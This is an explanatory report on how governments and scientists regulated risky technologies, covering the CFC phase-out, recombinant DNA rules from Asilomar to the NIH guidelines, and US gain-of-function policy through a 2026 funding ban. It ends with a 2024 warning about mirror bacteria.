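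The threat of American regulation explains the difference better. By 1986 Joseph Steed, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, believed that strict rules at home were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would at least also bind DuPont's European competitors, which had kept selling CFCs for spray cans after the American ban.

DuPont also wanted weaker limits than governments agreed to. It thought the science justified a limit on production but not an immediate cut, and it preferred to phase out CFCs over 20 or 30 years. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions, according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

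It did so before it had a finished substitute for the chemicals in their main uses. Its best candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioners, HFC-134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

New chemicals probably mattered more to the complete phase-out agreed in 1990 than to the 50% cut agreed in 1987, because Europe could make much of that cut with existing aerosol technology. DuPont's estimate that the new chemicals would take five years made a phase-out look feasible, and users had little reason to fight it because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

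The new market was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning, instead of waiting for a new solvent. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, a group of substitutes that still contain some chlorine.

Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 reported to AFEAS fell from 749,000 tonnes in 1986 to 34,000 in 2000, while production of HFC-134a rose from under 200 tonnes in 1990 to 132,000 in 2000. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut production of HFCs too.

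## Recombinant DNA, from a voluntary halt to research rules and back to product rules

The biologists who developed recombinant DNA asked for limits on it themselves, whereas DuPont spent a decade opposing limits on CFCs. Biologists can splice DNA from different organisms and put it into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides.

The alarm began with Paul Berg's work at Stanford on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Berg was joining its DNA to DNA from other sources. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that the hybrid could get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Laboratory workers might then carry bacteria containing tumour genes. Berg couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments. Accounts differ on whether he had planned to put the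 hybrid into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that he never intended to, while Time's *Doomsday* describes an implant he gave up.

### The halt of 1974

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and got *E. coli* to take up the plasmid and use the gene. That June, most of the scientists at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences that they were worried. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the Academy that biologists might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and suggested it set up a committee.

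The Academy turned to Berg. Researchers elsewhere were already asking for plasmids, and some of them wanted to do the tumour virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time. In April 1974 he met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July they published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

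- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay some worthwhile research.

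According to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the halt. Szilard had failed to get this kind of agreement from physicists in 1939, and several differences probably helped Berg. His group asked for less, since most recombinant DNA work could continue and the halt would likely end with the planned meeting. Its members were also leaders in the field who had stopped their own experiments, and no war was approaching.

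### Asilomar

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the halt, although almost nobody had data on the risks. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. It recommended that the rules be strict at first and that scientists revise them as they learned more.

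Much of the agreement depended on the idea of using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. A bacterium that dies in the human gut is safer even when somebody is careless, whereas air filters and locked doors only work if people use them properly. The participants thought such bacteria could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

They still wanted to put off a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

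### How the NIH guidelines worked

An NIH committee spent over a year turning these principles into detailed rules, which the agency issued on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains the rules, which banned six kinds of work, including any deliberate release of an organism containing recombinant DNA. Every other experiment needed both a physical and a biological level of containment.

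| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as preventing airborne droplets |
| P3 | A laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | Airlocks, changes of clothing and showers on leaving, as for the deadliest known microbes |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, which rarely settles in the gut |
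| EK2 | A weakened form of K-12, of which no more than about 1 in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that researchers had also tested in animals |

The EK2 standard was demanding. Singer describes a typical accident as involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped, the chance that any would survive was about 1 in 100,000. A large tank is much harder to make safe this way. Ten litres of a dense culture with about a billion bacteria per millilitre contain 10 trillion bacteria, of which 100,000 might survive. This helps explain why the rules also limited the size of cultures that made harmful products.

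The level depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Suppose a biologist wanted to cut up all the DNA of a chicken and put the fragments into *E. coli* without knowing what was on each one. This was called a "shotgun" experiment, and with bird DNA it required P3 and EK2. If she first purified a single fragment to 99% and showed that it carried no harmful genes, she could lower either level by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had isolated bacteria carrying one fragment and thoroughly checked that it was harmless, she needed only P2 and EK1.

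With human DNA, the same shotgun experiment would have required P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3. The committee assumed that DNA from humans and other primates was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in the human body. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the first combination was possible in practice, and few laboratories met the P4 standard. Experiments with DNA from a harmless bacterium that swaps genes with *E. coli* in nature required only P1 and EK1.

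These levels were informed guesses. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists, objected that if the ranking was wrong, the experiments the NIH considered safest could be the most dangerous, because they had the fewest physical barriers (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, 1976).

The guidelines were not law. At first they applied only to the NIH's own laboratories and to researchers it funded, who could lose their funding if they broke the rules. Other federal agencies that funded such research soon adopted them. Companies using their own money could ignore the rules, though most chose to follow them, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982). Nor could the government control the research by restricting specialized equipment, as it could with uranium enrichment, because recombinant DNA laboratories used ordinary benchtop equipment.

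### Cambridge makes its own rules

Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, scheduled a public hearing for the day the NIH issued its guidelines. He told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were not experts (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). Councillors asked whether there was zero risk, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which did not reassure the audience.

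In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt on P3 and P4 experiments, but the halt lasted about six months. It was a "good faith" request, though a complete ban remained possible while a board of residents studied the question for the city. The board's members included a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none of them did biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, and unanimously recommended letting the research continue under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

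The council passed almost all of the board's proposals into law on 7 February 1977, by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered everyone working in the city, whoever paid for the research. It added several duties:

- Any experiment at P3 also had to use bacteria that met at least the EK2 standard.
- Laboratories had to look for escaped organisms in their workers, including in their intestines, as far as the available technology allowed.
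- A city committee would review proposed experiments and visit laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

The ordinance also banned any experiment for which the NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. So nobody in Cambridge could do the shotgun experiment with human DNA, even in a P4 laboratory.

Several other cities passed their own rules, as did the states of New York and Maryland. Biologists feared a patchwork of local restrictions, but Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 companies now hold city permits for biological research. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks the settled rules helped attract Biogen in the early 1980s. Harvard and MIT probably mattered more, but the ordinance clearly didn't drive the industry away.

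### Why Congress never passed a law

The NIH system did not cover private research, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend the guidelines to everyone. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 separate bills between the guidelines and the end of 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and some would have imposed fines or prison terms. Two major bills got through committee, but neither the House nor the Senate voted on any of the 14.

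The safety standards caused little disagreement. Zimmerman (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for a House subcommittee, reports that Congress, the White House and the NIH all wanted to apply the existing guidelines to private work. The 1977 bills had run into trouble over administrative details, which attracted many amendments. The subcommittee responded with a simpler bill that would last only two years and set a $5,000 fine for violations.

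This left the question of pre-emption, which was whether the federal law would override local rules such as those in Cambridge. Universities lobbied hard for pre-emption, and environmental groups lobbied against it. In the Senate, Edward Kennedy wanted to let cities and states set stricter rules. By June 1978 his colleagues' aides expected the bill to fail without some form of federal override, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

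Scientists had also turned against legislation. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, who had helped write the guidelines, sent the NIH director a letter setting out evidence that they were too strict. In June, four years after the annual conference on nucleic acids had raised the alarm, 137 of that year's participants signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports.

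Pre-emption was the immediate obstacle, but Congress often settles such disputes when enough members think a law is urgent. In this case, estimates of the risk were falling, no accident had harmed the public, and companies were mostly following the rules anyway. In September 1978 Genentech announced that it had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin, which gave legislators a clear example of what a law might delay. No disaster revived the recombinant DNA bills the way Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide had revived stalled drug bills.

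### How the rules relaxed

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they needed revision within six months. He thought the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infectious disease, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on bacterial hosts in June 1977.

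The revision still took until the end of 1978. The participants at Asilomar had wanted rules that were easy to correct, as Collingridge later advised, but the NIH had issued the guidelines without any procedure for changing them. Critics of the research used each stage of the revision to demand more consultation. There were also two lawsuits, one aimed at stopping all recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced.

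The 1978 version of the NIH guidelines exempted many experiments, lowered the containment levels for others and included a procedure for further changes. The NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, the E. coli strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted almost all research with K-12.

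In April 1981, two prominent biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected the proposal, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a looser version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. The NIH has since used its grants in a similar way to control experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

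The lack of accidents before 1980 is weak evidence that recombinant DNA was safe, because strict containment could also explain it. The laboratory findings about K-12 are better evidence, because they concern what the bacterium does after it escapes. After 1981, laboratories did many more experiments with much less containment, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere. This record comes mostly from ordinary research with weak laboratory bacteria, so it is little help in judging experiments on dangerous germs.

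### The questions left out at Asilomar

The scientists at Asilomar acted before any known harm, but the main danger they feared turned out to be small. That makes it hard to credit them with preventing a disaster, as people often do (Katja Grace's 2015 case study examines this account). Asilomar is better evidence that scientists will restrain themselves for a few months and can agree on rules that let their work resume.

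Critics have objected to how the scientists chose what to discuss. Kennedy complained in 1975 that they "were making public policy, and they were making it in private". The Asilomar statement is almost entirely about keeping organisms inside laboratories. It doesn't address whether people should alter human genes or whether armies might use the technique to make weapons. Science for the People wanted a halt that also covered biological warfare research.

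Critics charge that the scientists kept to laboratory safety because it was the one subject on which they could claim to be the experts and so keep outsiders from regulating them. Some evidence supports this motive. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* quotes participants who feared "heavy legislation" if they failed to agree, and who thought guidelines were the fastest way back to research.

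Defenders of the scientists reply that the scientists themselves raised the alarm, when almost nobody else knew of any reason to worry. Berg said in 1977 that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*. Fredrickson concedes that the affair might one day look like an aberration, but he calls its beginnings honourable and thinks scientists facing similar uncertainty should again start cautiously.

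Both sides can be right, because scientists can want to avoid legislation and also worry about safety. Scientists who cared only about their freedom would hardly have begun with rules that proved too strict. It also made sense to deal first with experiments that colleagues were about to do. But the narrow agenda left the public with no part in the decision until the rules were nearly finished. Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976, against the wishes of some scientists, but the main proposals already existed by then. Issues in Science and Technology argues that self-policing was only a small part of how the country came to govern recombinant DNA, and that public negotiations in places like Cambridge built the trust that research needed.

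The reply on weapons is weaker. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. That was legally correct, but the Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was secretly running a huge germ weapons programme at the time. An NIH rule could not have stopped that programme either, since the Soviet laboratories didn't depend on American grants. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, biological weapons were one of the main topics.

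### Regulating the product in America and the process in Europe

By the early 1980s recombinant DNA had moved from research into products, which the NIH guidelines suited poorly. The FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982, under the ordinary law on new drugs. It was harder to tell which rules should apply to field tests. In 1983 the NIH allowed scientists at the University of California to release bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, but a federal judge blocked the test the next year because the agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects.

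In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among existing agencies under existing laws. The FDA would handle medicines and food, the Department of Agriculture would handle plants and animals, and the EPA would handle pesticides and many other uses of microbes. Its premise was that splicing genes is not dangerous in itself, so a product should face much the same checks as a similar product made in another way.

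The main point of control therefore moved from research to release. The NIH guidelines, by then much lighter, still applied to federally funded laboratories. Many products still needed approval before sale, so regulators did not go back to waiting for harm before acting.

The European Community instead adopted two directives in April 1990 that regulated organisms according to how they were made. One covered work with genetically modified microbes in laboratories and factories. The other required official consent, based on a risk assessment, before anyone released a genetically modified organism into the environment or put it on the market. Some member countries had already begun to write their own rules, and common rules would also keep the single market from being divided by national differences.

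Suppose two companies each develop a rapeseed plant that survives the same weedkiller. One inserts a gene, and the other exposes seeds to a chemical that causes random mutations and picks out the plants that survive the weedkiller. Under the 1990 directive, the first company needed consent for a field trial and the second did not, even if the two plants posed the same risk to neighbouring fields. Under the American principle, both should have faced the same checks.

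American practice didn't always follow the principle. From 1987 the Department of Agriculture required permits for many engineered plants because they contained DNA from plant pests, usually a bacterium that scientists used to insert the new gene. It didn't require these permits for similar plants bred conventionally.

An advantage of the European rule is that a company knows whether it is covered before anyone knows how dangerous its product is. But the rule is poorly targeted, because the method used to make a plant is only a rough guide to the harm it might do. The evidence that had led the NIH to relax its guidelines could not settle this dispute, because it showed that a weakened bacterium was unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, whereas crops have to survive in a field.

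## Gain-of-function research and control through funding

Some experiments take germs that infect people or animals and make them deadlier or more contagious. The US government has controlled this research by attaching conditions to funding, much as the NIH did with recombinant DNA.

People disagree about what "gain-of-function research" covers. In an FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) defined it as any modification of a biological agent that gives it "new or enhanced activity". That would include modifying bacteria to make human insulin. A useful rule has to be narrower. It must specify which germs and which changes count, and how likely an experiment must be to produce such a change before the rule applies.

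A dispute over work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much depends on the wording of the rules. Researchers there used NIH money to put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Viruses use these proteins to attach to cells. The modified virus could infect human cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Some critics argue that the federal rules of the time should have covered the experiment. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. The NIH reportedly decided that the rules didn't apply.

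Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that viruses mutate constantly, and that knowing which mutations are dangerous helps scientists watch for them and prepare vaccines. Opponents doubt that the research has led to any medicines, and think scientists could learn as much from safer methods such as computer modelling.

### Rules on possessing dangerous germs

Congress regulated the possession of dangerous germs before the debate over gain-of-function research began. After a man with white supremacist ties bought plague bacteria by mail order, a 1996 law required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed germs. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with two laws that extended the rules from transfer to possession. Laboratories had to register the listed germs they held,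 the FBI had to check the people who handled them, and holding any dangerous germ without a peaceful reason became a crime.

The FBI later concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had worked with the bacterium for years. He died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, background checks might well have cleared him.

These rules, now called the Federal Select Agent Program, apply no matter who pays for the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes them as a partial exception in a country with no general law on laboratory safety. But they rely on a list of germs, which works better against theft than against risky experiments. A researcher could start with an unlisted virus and end up with a much more dangerous one.

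### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people. Estimates in the early 2000s suggested that it killed about 60% of the people it infected. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often study flu in ferrets because it affects them much as it affects people.

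In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers back while the discussion continued. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which they later extended to a year.

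In March 2012 the board changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The viruses looked less dangerous in the revised papers, since the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Officials had also found no practical way to send the details only to scientists who needed them.

Dutch officials decided that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington, because European export controls cover knowledge about certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. He objected that this was basic research, which the rules exempt, but he applied and received the licence in April. His institute challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without settling whether the licence had been required.

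Neither government prevented anything in the end. Gregory Breit's committee began screening papers on fission in 1940, when most of the important work was still to come, but the biosecurity board saw the H5N1 papers only after the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. In February 2013, a month after the researchers' halt ended, the US government issued new rules for H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens. Yandell links these rules to the controversy in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Officials would review the riskiest H5N1 proposals before funding them.

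### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that dozens of its workers might have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a sample of milder bird flu with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Nobody fell ill as a result of these incidents.

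None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that staff at some of the country's best-equipped laboratories could make basic mistakes. The government cited them as its reason for reconsidering the research. On 17 October 2014, it stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses deadlier in mammals or more contagious among them through the air. MERS and SARS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

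The pause was fairly narrow. Researchers could still study natural viruses, isolated genes and computer models. The NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected. It could order contractors to stop the affected work, but it could only ask researchers who already had grants to pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

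The U.S. Government (2014) planned to finish a review and adopt a new policy in less than a year, but this took more than three years. The announcement surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, though the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news".

### Case-by-case review from 2017

In January 2017 the White House told agencies what a review system should look like, and that December the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, adopted one and ended the pause. The new framework covered work expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that people had made more contagious or more deadly and that was likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly in humans.

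A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the NIH thought the work would involve such a pathogen, it sent the proposal to a panel of officials from across the department, who weighed the risks against the benefits and could recommend funding it, changing it or turning it down. The framework was broader than the pause because it could apply to any pathogen, but it replaced a general halt with case-by-case approval.

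The review had limited reach. The panel saw only the projects the NIH chose to send, just a handful in the early years. The White House guidance was meant for every agency that funded such work, but only the health department ever adopted a review process.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that a virus that kills a small share of the people it infects can still do enormous damage if it spreads easily. A framework limited to highly deadly pathogens might not cover the next such virus. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the biosecurity board was proposing to drop the requirement for a high fatality rate.

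### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the review of pandemic pathogens with separate rules on dual-use research. It extended review to less deadly pathogens and applied to all federal agencies that fund such work. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the policy avoided the term "gain of function" because it was too vague. Scientists and their institutions would identify risky projects, and the funding agency would then review them.

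Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy was narrower than a proposal from the year before. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance but would not tell the public much about the risky projects.

Universities had spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 but never applied to them. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

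The replacement was due in early September 2025, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026. The rules had by then changed repeatedly:

| Policy | Research covered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work expected to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses deadlier or more contagious | No new funding, with exceptions |
| 2017 framework | Work on enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly deadly | Review before funding, in one department |
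| 2024 policy | Enhanced pathogens with a lower bar for deadliness, and a wider range of dual-use research | Review before funding, but the policy never took full effect |
| 2025 order | Work on any disease agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Funding suspended |
| 2026 policy | Similar outcomes, including work with only a "substantial risk" of achieving one | Funding banned |

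### The ban of 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. It must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of farm trade. It must also seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes:

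- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or more contagious
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes. The government may fund it only after a new review body has checked that it doesn't fall under the ban. The body will include experts in biology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and its members' names will be public. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that agencies would no longer assess their own work.

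The two categories are hard to tell apart. Suppose experts think an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus more contagious. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if the likelihood is "non-trivial", and 10% presumably qualifies. But the policy never defines "substantial risk", so 10% might count as that too, and the experiment would then be banned. According to a footnote, officials should weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible harm, so the ban is less absolute than it looks.

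Scientists must judge whether each of their proposals is covered and sign a statement saying so, which their institution must certify. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. If work already under way turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may treat one researcher's violation as the whole university's. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to payment. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who lie to obtain federal money can owe three times what the government lost.

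In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the definitions were broad, the line between the categories was ambiguous and the penalties were high. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

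The projects already on hold suggest that the restrictive outcome is a real possibility. The NIH had paused 40 projects under the 2025 order, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so few people expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. But research on how it becomes resistant to drugs could easily come under the third outcome on the list. Other paused projects studied antibodies and didn't use pathogens directly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

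NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until NIH had written its own detailed requirements. The 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance passed in mid-November. Later that month, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

### New evidence or the argument over COVID-19

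One explanation for the tightening is that officials learned more about the risk, which fits the changes up to 2024 fairly well. The 2014 accidents were evidence of how often careful laboratories make mistakes. Whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, the pandemic was evidence of how much damage a virus with a low fatality rate can do.

Nobody has reliable figures for the risk that a laboratory infection will start a pandemic. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby made a rough estimate. They put the chance of a worker catching an infection at about 0.2% a year for each high-security laboratory, and the chance of one such infection starting a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory per year of starting a pandemic. Because a pandemic flu could kill many millions of people, Lipsitch and Inglesby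 put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

Fouchier replied that his laboratory was far better protected than average, and calculated that an infection there would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Better records could narrow the gap, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no single database collects laboratory accidents in the United States, and that many are never reported outside the institution.

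The 2025 order and the 2026 ban are harder to attribute to new evidence. The seven outcomes closely follow a list in a 2012 federal policy on dual-use research. Under that policy, an experiment on the list required a review, and now it can lose its funding. No new study of laboratory accidents prompted the change. The White House's fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), instead states that laboratory accidents or similar incidents "likely caused" COVID-19 and a 1977 flu outbreak. Scientists had suspected for decades that human error played a role in the 1977 outbreak.

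The origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a laboratory or research accident. The Democratic members replied that the investigation hadn't established this and that a natural origin was still plausible.

The policy's treatment of China also suggests a political motive. It bans federal funding for any life sciences research in "countries of concern", however harmless the experiment. Fear of dangerous viruses can't explain a ban that broad. The argument over COVID-19 would explain it, but a wider rivalry with China could explain it equally well.

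Reason (2025) points out that fears of a laboratory-made pandemic were mainstream before COVID-19 and that the three previous administrations all restricted the research in some way, so politics didn't create the underlying worry. Most likely, accidents and the pandemic built support for stricter review, and the belief in a laboratory leak then turned review into a ban. If that belief is correct, the ban followed the worst laboratory accident in history. Governments limited CFCs before they knew what had caused the ozone hole, but an international scientific panel settled the cause within months. Nobody has been able to settle the origin of COVID-19, partly because China has not shared all the data.

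### Private and foreign laboratories

About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that the Congressional Research Service cites. The 2026 policy has little hold over much of it:

| Who does the work and who pays | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| Any laboratory, with federal money | The ban and the review apply |
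| An institution with federal life sciences funding, using private money for this project | It must check the project and report it to its main federal funder every year |
| A company or institute with no federal funding | Nothing, though it is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules |

A company that ignores the encouragement may find it harder to get federal funding later, which matters only to companies that want it. The select agent rules still apply to everyone, but they cover only the pathogens on their list.

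The 2025 order was supposed to close this gap. It gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and to draft a law if they needed one. The 2026 policy states that stopping all such research requires further legislation, and leaves it to a working group to explore the options. Bills in Congress have also focused mostly on federal funding. One would create a board to review federal grants, and another would deny grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function research.

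The same gap exists for synthetic DNA. From July 2027, scientists with NIH funding must buy it from suppliers that follow a new federal screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress needs to extend the screening to other buyers. The suppliers would be a more promising chokepoint than the research itself because many laboratories depend on them, although benchtop machines that make DNA are starting to reduce that dependence.

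The US government has less control over foreign laboratories. Fouchier gave some weight to American advice in 2011 partly because the NIH was funding his work. Ending funding for a Chinese laboratory means the United States no longer pays for dangerous work there, but it also removes the government's simplest way to influence the laboratory. The policy keeps that influence in other countries, where agencies may fund riskier projects if the laboratory meets American safety standards.

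### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of them. Its proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

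Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough food it could use, it might spread with little to stop it. These risks are theoretical, and the scientists expected that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. They still asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless someone could show that mirror life would be safe.

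The signatories included Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been trying to make a mirror cell and gave up the project. Paul Berg's group had also included scientists who set aside their own work, but Berg asked colleagues to postpone experiments they could already do and expected them to resume within months. The 2024 group asked for restraint years before anyone could make a mirror cell, and with no planned end. Asking this early should make it easier to comply, because no company sells mirror bacteria and few laboratories have built their work around them.

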